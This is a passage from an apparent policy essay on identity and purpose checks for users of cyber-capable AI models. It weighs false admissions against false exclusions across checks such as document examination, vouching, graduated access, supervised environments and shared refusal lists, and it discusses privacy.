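| Document examination | The document appears genuine | Crude forgers | Good forgers, anyone with a real document | Refusal of unusual, foreign or worn documents |
| Selfie match and liveness | The applicant is the person pictured | Most users of stolen documents | Willing stand-ins | Repeated failures, which some products inflict more on certain groups |
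| Company register | The company exists and has named officers | Invented companies, and false directors if the register verifies identity | Nominees, front companies | Forming a company, verifying identity from abroad |
| Statistical screening of companies | The company resembles known offenders | Shells with odd ownership or bad connections | New companies with ordinary-looking ownership | False alarms about foreign-run firms |
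| Vetting of purpose | The applicant's record fits the request | Impostors who know little of the field | Skilled people with a genuine record | Heavy for anyone with little published work |
| Monitoring | What the customer does with access | Sustained or conspicuous misuse | Short or ordinary-looking misuse | Lost confidentiality, mistaken suspension |

### Designs that might reduce both errors

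Making any one of these checks stricter usually reduces false admissions but increases false exclusions. A design that reduces both has to use better information or make access less useful to an attacker.

Vouching uses information from people who already know the applicant. Like the village moneylenders in Akerlof's example, they know things that a distant institution can't easily learn. An open-source foundation could confirm that someone has maintained a project for years, even if that person has no company or certificates. DNA suppliers have considered similar schemes. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* records proposals for the US government to keep lists of pre-approved customers, and *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes certificates that let authorised laboratories order hazardous sequences.

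An organisation that vouches for users needs something to lose, or it may approve anyone who asks. A developer could suspend its right to vouch after a serious abuse, though organisations would then hesitate to support newcomers. If only universities and large firms can vouch, the scheme helps people who already have institutional ties. It would reach more constrained users if small projects and national incident response teams could vouch too. An adversary with a long and respectable career would still get through.

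Access can also widen as a user builds a record of use. A new user would start with limited help on systems they have shown they control, and would gain access to more capabilities after months of ordinary work. This comes close to meeting Spence's condition, because an honest tester does that work anyway, while an impostor has to do it solely to gain access. A researcher with no credentials could also earn some this way. But the requirement only delays a patient state-backed group, and it can't help a defender without a record who needs the full model during an ongoing attack.

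In a supervised environment, the developer, or an organisation it trusts, would run the model on a sealed copy of the system under test, with no connection to outside targets. A criminal could not point the model at a victim, so identity matters less and the developer could ask for fewer documents. This suits a company's private software better than public code, because a flaw found in public code also exists outside the environment. For public code, the operator could send the findings to the project's maintainers first, as Anthropic's OSS Scanner does. Independent researchers would lose some control over their work, and someone would have to pay for the staff and computing power.

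Developers could also tell one another whom they have refused. This would hinder an impostor who applies to each company in turn, as the North Korean workers did when they used one stolen identity at several employers. But in the earlier example 98 per cent of the people refused were honest, so a shared list of refusals would mostly spread mistakes. One developer's faulty camera check could shut a researcher out of every leading model. Developers could keep much of the benefit by sharing only confirmed misuse and documents known to be stolen, provided that people on the list could find out and appeal.

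Cheaper vetting may help constrained users as much as any of these designs. A developer has little reason to spend $14 and 15 minutes vetting a customer who pays for one monthly subscription, but a $1.18 check is easier to justify. The saving helps these users only if the developer uses it to examine applicants it would otherwise have refused, rather than to process easy applicants faster.

### Privacy

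These checks give developers sensitive information, including passports, face scans, the names of company owners and records of unrepaired security flaws. Anyone who stole it could identify security researchers and learn what they were working on. Some researchers use false names for safety because they investigate governments or criminal groups, and others have promised their clients confidentiality. Disclosure may be a greater burden to these researchers than any fee, and refusing it is not evidence of bad intent.

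A developer can reduce the risk by holding less personal data. In the GSA study, vendors had to delete participants' data within 24 hours. Companies House gives each verified person a code to use for later appointments, so directors don't have to prove their identity again each time. An outside body could likewise issue a certificate confirming that it has verified a researcher, without telling the AI company the researcher's name. The body would keep a record of who holds each certificate and reveal it only after serious misuse. It would become a target for thieves, but researchers would have to trust one organisation instead of several.

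These measures answer the objection better for identity checks than for monitoring. The DNA screening system described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* uses cryptography to check an order for hazards without revealing the order. This is possible because the system compares each order with a database of known dangers. No such database distinguishes an authorised penetration test from an attack, so whoever monitors an AI model has to read at least some of the user's work.
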